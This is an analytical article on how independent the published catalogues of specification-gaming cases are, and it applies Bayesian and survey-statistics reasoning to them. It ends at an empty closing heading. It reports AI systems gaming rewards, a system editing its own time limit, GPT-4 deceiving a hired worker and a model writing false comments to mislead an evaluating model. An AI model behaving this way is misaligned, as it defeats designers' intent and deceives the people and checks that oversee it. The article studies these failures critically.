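# How independent are the catalogued cases of specification gaming?

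## What do the catalogues of specification gaming contain, and what are they used to argue?

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the designer intended. People who build learning systems have shared stories about it for decades, and since 2018 some of them have collected these stories in published catalogues, where each entry is a row or an anecdote. Writers on AI safety often cite the catalogues to support the general claim that systems built to maximize a score tend to find ways of scoring that nobody wanted. How well the catalogues support that claim depends on how many separate pieces of evidence they contain.

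An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour, and two kinds of optimizer produced most of the entries. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and learns by trial and error to increase their total. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. In both methods, the designer writes the scoring rule, and the search finds behaviour that scores well. The search usually runs in a simulator, software that computes what would happen to a robot, a creature or a game character, because simulated trials run much faster than real ones.

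Designers usually can't score exactly what they want. The goal may be hard to define, or an untrained agent may reach it so rarely that it never gets a reward to learn from. So designers reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. For example, they might reward a robot for the distance it covers before it falls, instead of for walking well. A proxy works as long as the behaviour that raises it also serves the goal.

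### The boat race

The best-known failure of a proxy comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used it as the reward and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games.

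The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

The optimizer worked correctly here. The score was an adequate proxy for winning when people played, because they already wanted to win the race, but a poor one for an agent guided only by the score. The loophole depended on the course as well as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had lacked a lagoon.

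Later writers disagree about what sort of case CoastRunners is. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which a designer adds for intermediate progress to make a task learnable. OpenAI describes the points as the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a research interface to emulated Atari 2600 games, whereas OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents. The example holds under any of these accounts, but whether this most famous entry shares a platform or a habit of reward design with other cases depends on which account one reads.

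### Three catalogues

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, is the earliest of the three main catalogues. It covers digital evolution, meaning evolutionary algorithms that run in software or on programmable hardware. It contains 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about the work of more than 50 researchers.

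Only part of that total is specification gaming. The compilers sorted the anecdotes into four categories, and two of them fit the definition. One covers badly chosen fitness functions. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they evolved tall rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. The other covers software and hardware bugs. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would gently brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. These two categories contain eleven stories with their own headings, and several of the stories include more than one case. The remaining categories cover legitimate surprises, such as a digital organism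 that counted its steps to stop exactly at the end of a trail, and resemblances between evolved designs and living things.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started the second catalogue, the master list, in April 2018. It is a public spreadsheet that draws on earlier lists and outside contributions. It covers any kind of optimizer, not just digital evolution, but includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack, leaving out solutions that are merely surprising or poor. It opened with about 30 examples, and Krakovna and colleagues put the number at around 60 in April 2020. A copy from April 2024, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest of which cites a source from 2021. Most entries describe the behaviour in a sentence or two and name the original authors and whoever supplied the example.

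The catalogued cases vary widely. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, twice won a fleet-design competition by exploiting its rules, for instance by spending the whole budget on huge numbers of stationary, defenceless ships. A hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while training a text generator, which then produced fluent but obscene text.

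The third catalogue, *AI Finds A Way*, appeared in August 2026. Dharna and colleagues present it as a sequel to the collection on digital evolution, extended to machine learning in general. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, and the compilers count 16 of them as newly documented. Here too the total includes successes, such as the program AlphaGo's unexpected move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The section on reward hacking has twelve anecdotes. Agents exploited a score in six of them and the environment around it in the other six.

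One research platform supplied a case to each half. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles built on the strategy game StarCraft II, designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which regenerate their shields. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the units off. In other training runs on the platform, agents learned to leave the zone in which the training software controlled them, which handed their units over to the game's competent built-in player.

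The count of twelve gaming cases in this catalogue is loose. Some cases that plainly fit the definition appear in a different section, on large models trained on internet data. In one of these, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack was supposed to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the success check passed. The twelve do include a safety test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The testers had suggested hiring someone and carried out the actions themselves. The model deceived the worker, but it is hard to name the score it gamed.

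The catalogues also differ on what counts as gaming. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for walking gaits in a simulated six-legged robot, covering every combination of how long each foot touches the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The compilers filed this under valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues report a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground, after researchers removed the rule ending a trial when it fell. They call the two exploits similar, but file theirs under reward hacking.

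Laidlaw (2025) introduced his talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the boat race and remarked that people know reward hacking when they see it. Under his own, stricter definition, gaming occurs when a system pursues a proxy that made sense within one range of behaviour and, as a result, does worse at the true objective outside that range. The compilers apply no such test. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from welcome to unwanted, with no objective way to divide them.

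### From many cases to a general claim

Krakovna has explained that the master list's length makes it harder to dismiss. People who hear one example tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole, and each loophole does look obvious in hindsight, but this reply is much less convincing against fifty examples. She concludes that repairing objectives one flaw at a time does not scale, so the problem needs a general solution. Krakovna and colleagues likewise offer the list to demonstrate "the sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game an objective.

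Some entries support her point on their own. When William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it placed all the atoms at a single point in space, which the physicists' energy model didn't rule out. They patched the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. However, the argument from fifty loopholes works only if the loopholes are different. If ten entries exploit the same weakness in one simulator, a single repair fixes all ten, and the objection that the designer could just fix the problem is stronger than the length of the list implies.

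Lehman and colleagues rely more on the variety of their anecdotes than on the number. They argue that this variety shows how common and widespread surprises are in digital evolution, though they offer no formal proof that it will surprise its users. They also suggest that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. Dharna and colleagues extend this reasoning across methods, writing that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms routinely discover similar exploits. They take this recurrence as support for the view that mischief is "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents.

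They add a case from outside both methods. CycleGAN is a pair of image-generating networks trained to translate pictures from one style to another and back. Casey Chu and colleagues had it turn aerial photographs into maps and then restore the photographs. It learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint to see, and to use that pattern to restore the photograph. The case is valuable because it involves no game score or simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues infer from it that gaming can occur in any objective-maximizing system, but one example from a new family of methods shows only that gaming can occur in that family.

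Arguments of this kind often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that specification gaming happens, that it is frequent, and that optimization in general tends to produce it.

One well-documented case, such as the boat race, is enough to prove that gaming happens. Further entries only guard against the possibility that a report was mistaken.

The number of entries in a catalogue doesn't show how often specification gaming happens. Sixty-two entries could arise whether one project in ten goes wrong or one in ten thousand, because a call for anecdotes brings in no reports of runs in which nothing odd occurred. Where the catalogues give hints about rates, the hints vary. Peter Krcah's attempts to evolve jumping creatures only occasionally produced motionless towers that scored well by being tall. In a hide-and-seek game that Bowen Baker and colleagues built, hiders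 ran endlessly away from the play area "in rare cases", according to *Specification Gaming Examples*. Krakovna and colleagues write that gaming behaviours are common and mention their 60 or so examples in the same sentence, but the number of examples alone cannot show that the behaviours are common.

The claim about a general tendency is the broadest, because it covers optimizers and tasks that nobody has tried yet. One argument for it does not depend on a list of cases. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong objective that a weaker algorithm would miss, so flaws in the objective should matter more as optimizers improve. The catalogues are meant to provide evidence for this expectation, and for that purpose the diversity of the cases matters more than their number. If every known case came from one simulator with faulty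 collision code, either a general tendency of optimizers or the faulty code could explain them. Ten more cases from the same simulator would not help decide between these explanations, but a case with a different platform, reward and research team would count against the faulty code explanation.

Many entries in the catalogues have a shared source, even though they range from vacuum cleaners and carbon atoms to racing boats and maps. A shared source here means anything common to two entries that could explain both. Three rows of the master list describe creatures that Sims evolved for his 1994 work. Six of the twelve cases in the reward hacking section of *AI Finds A Way* are also on the master list. Dharna and colleagues cite the elbow-walking robot and the hip-sliding humanoid as the same exploit reached by different kinds of optimizer. But even those two came from experiments that sorted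 gaits by the same measure, the share of time each foot spends on the ground. If a few simulators, scoring habits and research groups account for most of the entries, anyone who argues from the length of the list has counted the same evidence several times.

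## When do many similar cases count as less evidence than their number suggests?

Counting the same evidence several times can make weak support look close to proof. The size of this error depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent is twice as likely to game its objective in a certain experiment if optimizers generally tend to do so than if they don't. A report that the agent did game it then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a reader should multiply the odds that optimizers have this tendency by that ratio.

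If ten such cases are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A reader who began at 10 to 1 against a general tendency would end at about 100 to 1 in favour. If the ten cases are copies of a single case, the combined ratio is only 2, and the same reader should end at 5 to 1 against. Few catalogue entries are outright copies, so most overlapping cases fall between these extremes.

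### How a common cause breaks independence

Ratios multiply when the cases are conditionally independent. Two observations, E₁ and E₂, are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if someone who already takes H to be true learns nothing about one from the other. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same equation must also hold given the rival hypothesis.

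Cases that bear on one hypothesis are rarely independent unless we take the truth or falsity of that hypothesis as given. One case of gaming makes a general tendency more probable, and a general tendency makes the next case more probable. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* makes this point about scientific results in general. This link through the hypothesis is what makes the cases evidence at all, but they count as less evidence than their number suggests when they are also linked through something else. In the diagram, an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it directly influences.

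```
Separate simulators             One shared simulator

 general tendency                general tendency
    |        |                      |        |
    v        v                      v        v
 case 1   case 2                 case 1   case 2
    ^        ^                      ^        ^
    |        |                      |        |
 fault    fault                     +---+----+
 in A     in B                          |
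                                    fault in A
```

Cases from separate simulators are linked only by the general tendency, but cases from the same simulator can also be linked by a fault in it. If there is no general tendency, case 1 still makes such a fault more probable, which in turn makes case 2 more probable. The cases are therefore not independent under that hypothesis, and multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence for a general tendency.

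Suppose, as an invented example, that if there is a general tendency to game objectives, an agent does so with probability 0.8 in any simulator. If there is no such tendency, it does so with probability 0.8 in a faulty simulator and never in a sound one, and half of all simulators are faulty. One case is then twice as likely if the tendency exists (0.8 against 0.4), and ten cases from ten different simulators are 1,024 times as likely. Ten cases from one simulator have a probability of 0.8¹⁰ with the tendency and half of 0.8¹⁰ without it. They are still only twice as likely if the tendency exists, so nine of the ten experiments add no evidence for it.

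Overlap weakens the evidence less at first if the shared fault was improbable. Suppose that only one simulator in twenty is faulty, and that without a general tendency agents still game their objectives in sound simulators with probability 0.2. One case now has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Two cases from the same simulator give 9.1 and three give 15.4, but the ratio stays below 20, the inverse of the fault's probability, however many cases that simulator produces. Three cases from three different simulators give 42. A second case from a well-tested simulator therefore adds substantial evidence, but by the twentieth, each new case adds almost none.

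### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. In 1889 Edward Tylor, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, tabulated the customs of about 350 peoples. He hoped to infer from the recurrence of customs that they depended on causes acting on all of mankind, much as writers on AI safety infer a general tendency from recurring exploits. He counted how often two customs occurred together and compared the count with the number expected by chance. Naming a parent after a child coincided 22 times with a husband living with his wife's family, compared with 11 expected by chance. It coincided 14 times with a husband ceremonially avoiding his wife's relatives, compared with four expected by chance.

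The statistician Francis Galton, after whom the difficulty is named, raised it in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. Related or neighbouring peoples may have inherited both customs from common ancestors or borrowed them together, in which case they are not separate trials. Suppose all of Tylor's peoples came in pairs with identical customs. The proper comparison would then be 11 coincidences against an expected 5.5, instead of 22 against 11. The ratio is still two to one, but the evidence is much weaker. If coincidences follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, chance would produce 22 or more about once in 440 times when 11 are expected, and 11 or more about once in 40 times when 5.5 are expected.

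*Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* separates associations that are purely historical, purely functional, or a mixture of both. It proposes ordering societies along routes of diffusion and using the distance between similar ones to remove repetitions. The mixed associations have a close parallel in specification gaming. A society may borrow a custom and keep it because it suits local life, so borrowing weakens the evidence for a functional explanation but does not eliminate it. Likewise, a research group that reuses another group's simulator or scoring rule may end up with the same exploit, but its optimizer still had to find it.

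### Estimating an effective number

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of loss. A pollster who interviews ten people in each of a hundred villages usually learns less than one who interviews a thousand people picked at random, because neighbours resemble one another. Lynn and Gabler give the expression that Leslie Kish used in 1965 for the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. It is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number, the number of fully independent cases that would carry the same information:

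n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 11 cases all come from one platform, n and m are both 11. They count as 11 cases if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 2 and the effective number is 5.5, so even this slight correlation halves the evidence. At ρ = 0.5 the divisor is 6 and the effective number is about 1.8. Adding cases from the same platform can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 10 when ρ = 0.1 and 2 when ρ = 0.5.

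Kish proposed the formula on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived it from a statistical model and showed that it can serve as a conservative value for the actual design effect. Survey designers choose their clusters at random and can estimate ρ from the answers. Nobody drew the catalogue entries at random, and ρ can't be estimated from the entries alone because they all record the same outcome, that gaming occurred. Any value of ρ for a catalogue is therefore a guess, so it is sensible to try several values.

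The inverse Simpson number, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species in a habitat, does not require a value for ρ. One sorts the entries into groups by shared source, writes nᵢ for the size of each group, and computes:

effective number = (Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ²

Twelve entries in four groups of three are equivalent to 144/36, or 4, independent entries. Twelve entries in groups of nine, one, one and one are equivalent to 144/84, or about 1.7. The calculation treats entries within a group as duplicates and entries in different groups as independent. It is the same as Kish's formula with ρ set to 1 and the cluster size averaged over entries instead of clusters. It also requires each entry to belong to exactly one group, although a real entry may share a simulator with one case and a research team with another.

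The inverse Simpson number gives every entry equal weight, so one large group lowers the result. In the uneven example, counting each source once would still give four cases, but the effective number is 1.71. Adding a tenth entry to the large group would lower it to 1.64, although even a worthless entry would not reduce the existing evidence. The number is therefore a better guide to how much a list's length overstates its evidence than to how much evidence the list contains.

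### Overlap depends on the rival hypothesis

In both formulas, overlap is a fixed property of a list. However, whether a shared source matters depends on the rival explanation being considered. If that explanation is that a particular simulator is buggy, more cases from the same simulator cannot count against it, however many there are.

Schupbach illustrates the point with the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jittering in water. He first thought the motion was peculiar to this pollen, but pollen from other plants moved in the same way. A vital force in living matter was still a possible cause, and testing more pollen could not have ruled it out, since such a force would move any pollen. So Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and these moved too. Later experimenters varied the liquid,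 the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin had concluded, in agreement with Einstein's molecular theory of 1905, that the motion originated in the fluid.

On Schupbach's account, a result is robust when it survives changes that would have made it disappear if a rival explanation were true. A new experiment adds useful diversity if we would expect the result under the favoured explanation and its absence under a rival that has not yet been ruled out. The new experiment can be nearly identical to earlier ones in every other respect. Brown's pollen and mineral trials both used water and the same method of suspension, so they shared many possible sources of error, but they differed in the one respect that mattered for testing whether a vital force caused the motion. Schupbach argues that measures of probabilistic independence miss this kind of diversity.

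He also derives how much the favoured hypothesis gains when an experiment eliminates a rival, which depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 30 percent to a general tendency, 50 percent to a fault in one simulator, and 20 percent to all other explanations. Another case from that simulator would be equally probable under all three, so it would not change these probabilities. A case from an unrelated platform would eliminate the fault as an explanation of the whole set. If the remaining explanations fit the new case equally well, the probability of a general tendency would rise from 30 to 60 percent.

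How much a pair of similar cases counts as evidence therefore depends on which rival explanation it is used against. The elbow-walking robot and the hip-sliding humanoid are two cases against the suggestion that only evolutionary algorithms find such tricks. But because both were scored on the same measure of gait, they are much closer to a single case against the suggestion that this measure invites the trick.

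Several cases from one source can also be more informative than one. The two failures in William Punch's search for carbon structures shared a team, a task and software, yet the second was evidence against the idea that a single missing rule was to blame, though not against the idea that the energy model was unusually crude. Anyone who gives an effective number of cases for the master list, or for any other catalogue, therefore needs to state which rival explanation the cases are being used to test.

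Choosing the rivals takes judgement, and knowledge of the field can change the choice. Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, observes that scientists before James Clerk Maxwell were right to regard optical and electromagnetic phenomena as diverse, but scientists today consider them closely related. Similarly, two exploits may look unrelated until someone finds that both depend on the same piece of code.

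*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when a result is obtained from different models instead of different experiments. That concern applies when someone uses a simulated robot to predict how a real one will behave. It matters less for the claim that gaming occurs, because an agent that exploits a simulator has still gamed its objective, even if the physics is unrealistic.

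### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Most people would expect ten cases from ten sources to support a hypothesis better than ten from one. Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, examines a version which holds that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The philosophers John Earman and Paul Horwich have offered well-known explanations of why this should be so, and both explanations have met objections.

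Earman (1992) measured the diversity of evidence by how slowly new items become predictable from earlier ones. If a hypothesis H entails the evidence E, Bayes' theorem reduces to P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E), so H gains most from a collection that was improbable beforehand. Repeated cases from one simulator soon become predictable and add little support. Wayne objects that Earman confuses the correlation between items with how surprising each one is. In November 1974, two particle accelerators independently discovered the J/ψ particle. The two results were highly correlated, but they supported the electroweak model of subatomic interactions more than a wide range of less surprising results did. A few correlated but very surprising cases can therefore be stronger evidence than many varied, predictable ones.

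Horwich (1982) had earlier given an explanation close to Schupbach's, that diverse evidence is valuable because it eliminates more of the plausible alternatives. Wayne answers with a numerical counterexample in which the tested hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2 and its two rivals have priors of 0.2 and 0.6. The diverse evidence has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 under the three hypotheses, in that order, and the similar evidence has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The diverse evidence is less probable than the similar evidence under both rivals, as Horwich requires, yet it multiplies the probability of the tested hypothesis by only 0.56, while the similar evidence multiplies it by 1.03.

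Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, replies that the comparison is unfair, because a factor below 1 means that the diverse evidence disconfirms the hypothesis. He shows that Horwich's claim becomes a theorem if both sets of evidence confirm the hypothesis and the hypothesis fits both equally well. But he also shows that evidence which looks more spread out does not always eliminate more rivals, especially when the tested hypothesis is complicated. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* likewise finds that Horwich's approach establishes the thesis only in a fairly narrow domain.

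A more surprising objection comes from Bovens and Hartmann (2002). In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, they modelled an instrument that may or may not be reliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the hypothesis is true. They asked whether two positive reports confirm a hypothesis more if they come from one instrument or from two.

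In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. Each instrument has a probability r = 0.2 of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a = 0.2. The effect under test occurs with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.80, but one from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77. Because an unreliable instrument rarely gives a positive report, two in a row suggest that the instrument works, and that gain in trust outweighs the loss of independence. Positive reports from two instruments support the hypothesis more than two from one instrument exactly when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half.

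This result would support the value of repeated cases only if shared sources failed at random. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaces the random errors with systematic ones, so an unreliable source is always biased in the same direction. Claveau and Grenier extend this model and prove that, under systematic error, sources with fully independent reliability always confirm more than a source with fully shared reliability. A faulty simulator is more like a systematically biased source than a randomly erring one, because the fault stays in the code, where later searches can find it too.

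Claveau and Grenier found a different exception that still holds after the change. They compared repeated tests of one consequence of a hypothesis with tests of two different consequences. In their example, the source is 75 percent likely to be reliable, and each consequence has only a 33 percent chance of occurring even if the hypothesis is true. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report on the same consequence leaves it at 0.79, but one on a different consequence lowers it to 0.67. Two improbable successes from one source make bias a better explanation, and the probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08 to 0.39 and then to 0.67. Similarly, a research group that kept reporting different and remarkable exploits could give a reader reason to doubt all of them.

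They conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes reach a compatible view using a model in which reliable sources also make random errors and biased sources sometimes give negative reports. The thesis fails in that model too, but for a different reason, and they infer that the value of agreeing results always depends on assumptions about how the results came about.

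In Bovens and Hartmann's model, it is fairly clear that a is close to 1 for a catalogue, because catalogues leave out uneventful runs and an unreliable contributor can therefore appear only with a positive report. Whenever a is above one half, (1 − a)(1 − r) is below one half for every possible r, so two positive reports from separate sources provide more confirmation than two from the same source.

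## Who compiles the catalogues, and how do cases get in?

A case enters a catalogue only if an optimizer exploits its objective, a researcher notices and tells other people, and the story reaches a compiler who decides that it belongs. Catalogues therefore leave out uneventful runs, and cases drop out at every step. The people involved often know one another.

A shared community can make similar failures more likely by steering its members towards the same tasks, simulators and scoring rules. It also influences which failures people look for, write about and pass on. But it can't make an optimizer find a bug. GenProg, which repairs programs by evolutionary search, once changed a faulty sorting program to output an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. That failure depended on the flaw in the test and on the search finding it, not on who later reported it.

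### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose a project ends in specification gaming with probability p, and a case that has occurred gets through all the later steps with probability q. For a project that a reader picked out in advance, q makes no difference to the likelihood ratio. If p is p₁ when optimizers have a general tendency to game objectives and p₀ when they don't, the ratio for that project appearing in a catalogue is:

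p₁q / p₀q = p₁ / p₀

However, a catalogue's compilers picked its projects after learning the results, from an unknown number of projects, n. The expected number of entries is n × p × q, so readers can't work out n, p or q from the catalogue's length alone.

Multiplying together a likelihood ratio for each entry is appropriate for a planned series of experiments but not for a catalogue, because if enough projects are run, a few dozen bizarre cases will turn up even if optimizers rarely game anything. A catalogue can still show that gaming occurs on different platforms, under different rewards and in different teams, because that conclusion doesn't depend on how many projects the compilers never heard about.

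### Noticing and telling

Gaming is easy to miss because it produces a good score. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that his team saw rewards rising in the StarCraft battles and thought training was going to plan. They discovered that the agents were handing their units over to the built-in player only when they looked at the behaviour. The NetHack agent that used hallucination to complete the Oracle task had reached an unprecedented 40 percent success rate before its designers examined its behaviour.

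Behaviour that looks absurd on a screen is probably easier to catch than an exploit in a table of numbers. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the master list, 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture. Krakovna has said that the list appeals to people partly because it is fun to read, and that they often post their favourite examples on Twitter. Both tendencies favour cases involving simulated bodies and video games, so the large share of these cases in the catalogues doesn't show that optimizers game such tasks more often than, say, scheduling or pricing.

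Researchers who notice a case often have little reason to publish it. Lehman and colleagues observed that people in their field tended to treat such results as obstacles to overcome, and passed the stories on by word of mouth. Some cases reached the master list informally. The robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards comes from a tweet, which the list credits to a Tumblr blog. Another entry, about an evolved image classifier that inferred the labels of pictures from where they were stored on the hard drive, originally comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News.

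### Who supplied the master list

Krakovna started the list with 30 examples, and contributors later added 20 through an online form. She gives most of the credit to the people who found and summarized the cases. Her own part was to put the entries into a common format, shorten some summaries and check that each behaviour was a clear hack. She estimated that this took about ten hours in total, which is roughly twelve minutes per example. That is enough time to apply a definition consistently but not to reinvestigate the experiments.

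The credit column of *Specification Gaming Examples* records who supplied each entry. The table below counts an entry with several credits under the largest of its credited sources.

| Route into the master list | Entries |
|---|---|
| The catalogue by Lehman and colleagues | 14 |
| Gwern Branwen's list | 10 |
| Jan Leike | 5 |
| Anonymous submissions through the form | 4 |
| Rohin Shah | 3 |
| Other named sources, or no credit | 26 |

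Of the 62 entries, 32 came through two earlier lists and two individuals. Two of the 14 from Lehman and colleagues cite their catalogue as the original source. For all 14, the master list repeats the earlier catalogue without adding a second report. The contributors also include colleagues of the curator. Leike, Ramana Kumar and Matthew Rahtz, who together supplied seven entries, wrote the 2020 article on specification gaming with her (Krakovna and colleagues).

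Cases supplied by the same person can still be independent. Branwen, a writer who collects such cases, supplied ten entries, but they describe work by ten different sets of authors between 1998 and 2019. They include a bicycle that circled its goal, a football robot that vibrated against the ball and a text generator with a reversed reward. If the rival explanation is a faulty simulator or a careless research group, it doesn't matter that one person collected all ten.

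Leike's five entries overlap much more. They come from three papers, and four of them describe agents in Atari games that exploited a learned model of what people wanted. In one, a Pong agent did this by bouncing the ball back and forth. The entries share a name in the credit column, but the evidence is weaker because they also share papers, methods and games.

The dates also suggest that attention influenced the list. It opened in April 2018, and 32 of its 62 entries are dated 2017 to 2019. None is dated 2020, and only one is dated 2021. The growth of reinforcement learning could explain the rise, but it explains the sudden drop poorly. Several of the cases that Dharna and colleagues describe come from papers and projects of 2022 to 2024, so gaming didn't stop after 2019. More likely, people submitted fewer cases or did less to maintain the list.

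### Laboratories

Companies that write readable accounts of their failures get more of them into the catalogues. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, five entries cite OpenAI's website as their original source: the boat race, the hide-and-seek game, a robot hand, and agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Another, the Pong case, links to DeepMind's website. Both companies may have more entries, because most of the others link to papers without giving the authors' employers.

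The robot hand and the Pong case both come from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind that trained agents on people's judgements of short video clips. In the robot task, the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Counting by laboratory puts one case under OpenAI and one under DeepMind, which wrongly suggests that the two companies independently found that a learned reward can be gamed. The two cases are better treated as results from one project, which reduces the six entries to five projects.

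OpenAI is also prominent in the 2026 catalogue. Four of its twelve reward hacking anecdotes come from OpenAI's blog posts or technical reports, according to Dharna and colleagues' list of origins, and three of those four are also on the master list. This doesn't show that OpenAI's systems game their objectives more than other companies' systems do, because a company that didn't publish its failures would appear in these catalogues less often.

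A common employer is also weaker evidence of overlap between cases than a common platform. The five OpenAI entries involve several games and simulators, so no single software fault could explain them all. The shared laboratory is more relevant to the suggestion that the same group designed its rewards carelessly, but cases from universities, hobbyists and other companies count against that as a general explanation.

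### The 2026 call for anecdotes

Dharna and colleagues reprint the message they used to collect their cases. They posted it to their own networks and on public social media. They also wrote directly to researchers who seemed likely to have a suitable story, or who had already told them one, for example over drinks at a conference. People could pass on a case they knew only second-hand, along with the name of someone who might give a first-hand account.

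The call asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and included a sample anecdote as a guide to length, detail and "surprise factor". It also said that AI constantly surprises researchers and that such stories matter as society deals with AI safety and existential risk. These instructions suit a search for striking cases, but they discourage reports of agents that did what their designers wanted, or of dull exploits that were quick to fix.

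The compilers also mostly left out staged demonstrations, in which researchers set up a test to see whether a system will deceive or manipulate, because they wanted surprises that arose while people were working on something else. This removes many cases in which the experimenters created the temptation themselves, although the compilers kept one exception, the test in which GPT-4 misled a hired worker about a CAPTCHA.

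Three people connect the catalogues. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune compiled both the 2018 collection and its 2026 sequel, and Krakovna, who curates the master list, joined them for the sequel. According to the call, AI safety researchers' interest in the first collection partly motivated the new one. David Ha, Nathan Lambert and Peter Vamplew, who are thanked for anecdotes in the 2026 acknowledgements, also appear in the master list's credit column.

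The catalogue includes some of the compilers' own research. At least one of the 26 anecdotes comes from a paper Clune co-wrote, about the AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research. When its experiments ran past a two-hour limit, the system edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Another compiler, Cong Lu, supplied new details of that case, and Clune supplied details of the hide-and-seek game.

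The search methods provide a less obvious connection. Two anecdotes about large language models involve MAP-Elites, an algorithm Clune helped invent that fills an archive with varied solutions. In one of them, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model sorted them by the skills they required. The first model added comments listing skills that the code didn't use, and the second relied on these comments when sorting. The humanoid that slid on its hips came from an algorithm based on Novelty Search, which Lehman co-developed and which rewards new behaviour.

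Methods that search for variety will probably find unusual solutions to a task sooner than methods that only try to raise a score. So the compilers' community may have affected how often gaming occurred in these projects, as well as which cases people reported. That is a reason not to generalize from these three anecdotes to optimizers that don't search for variety. But the language model's acceptance of false comments was a real weakness that MAP-Elites did not cause.

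### How many cases are missing?

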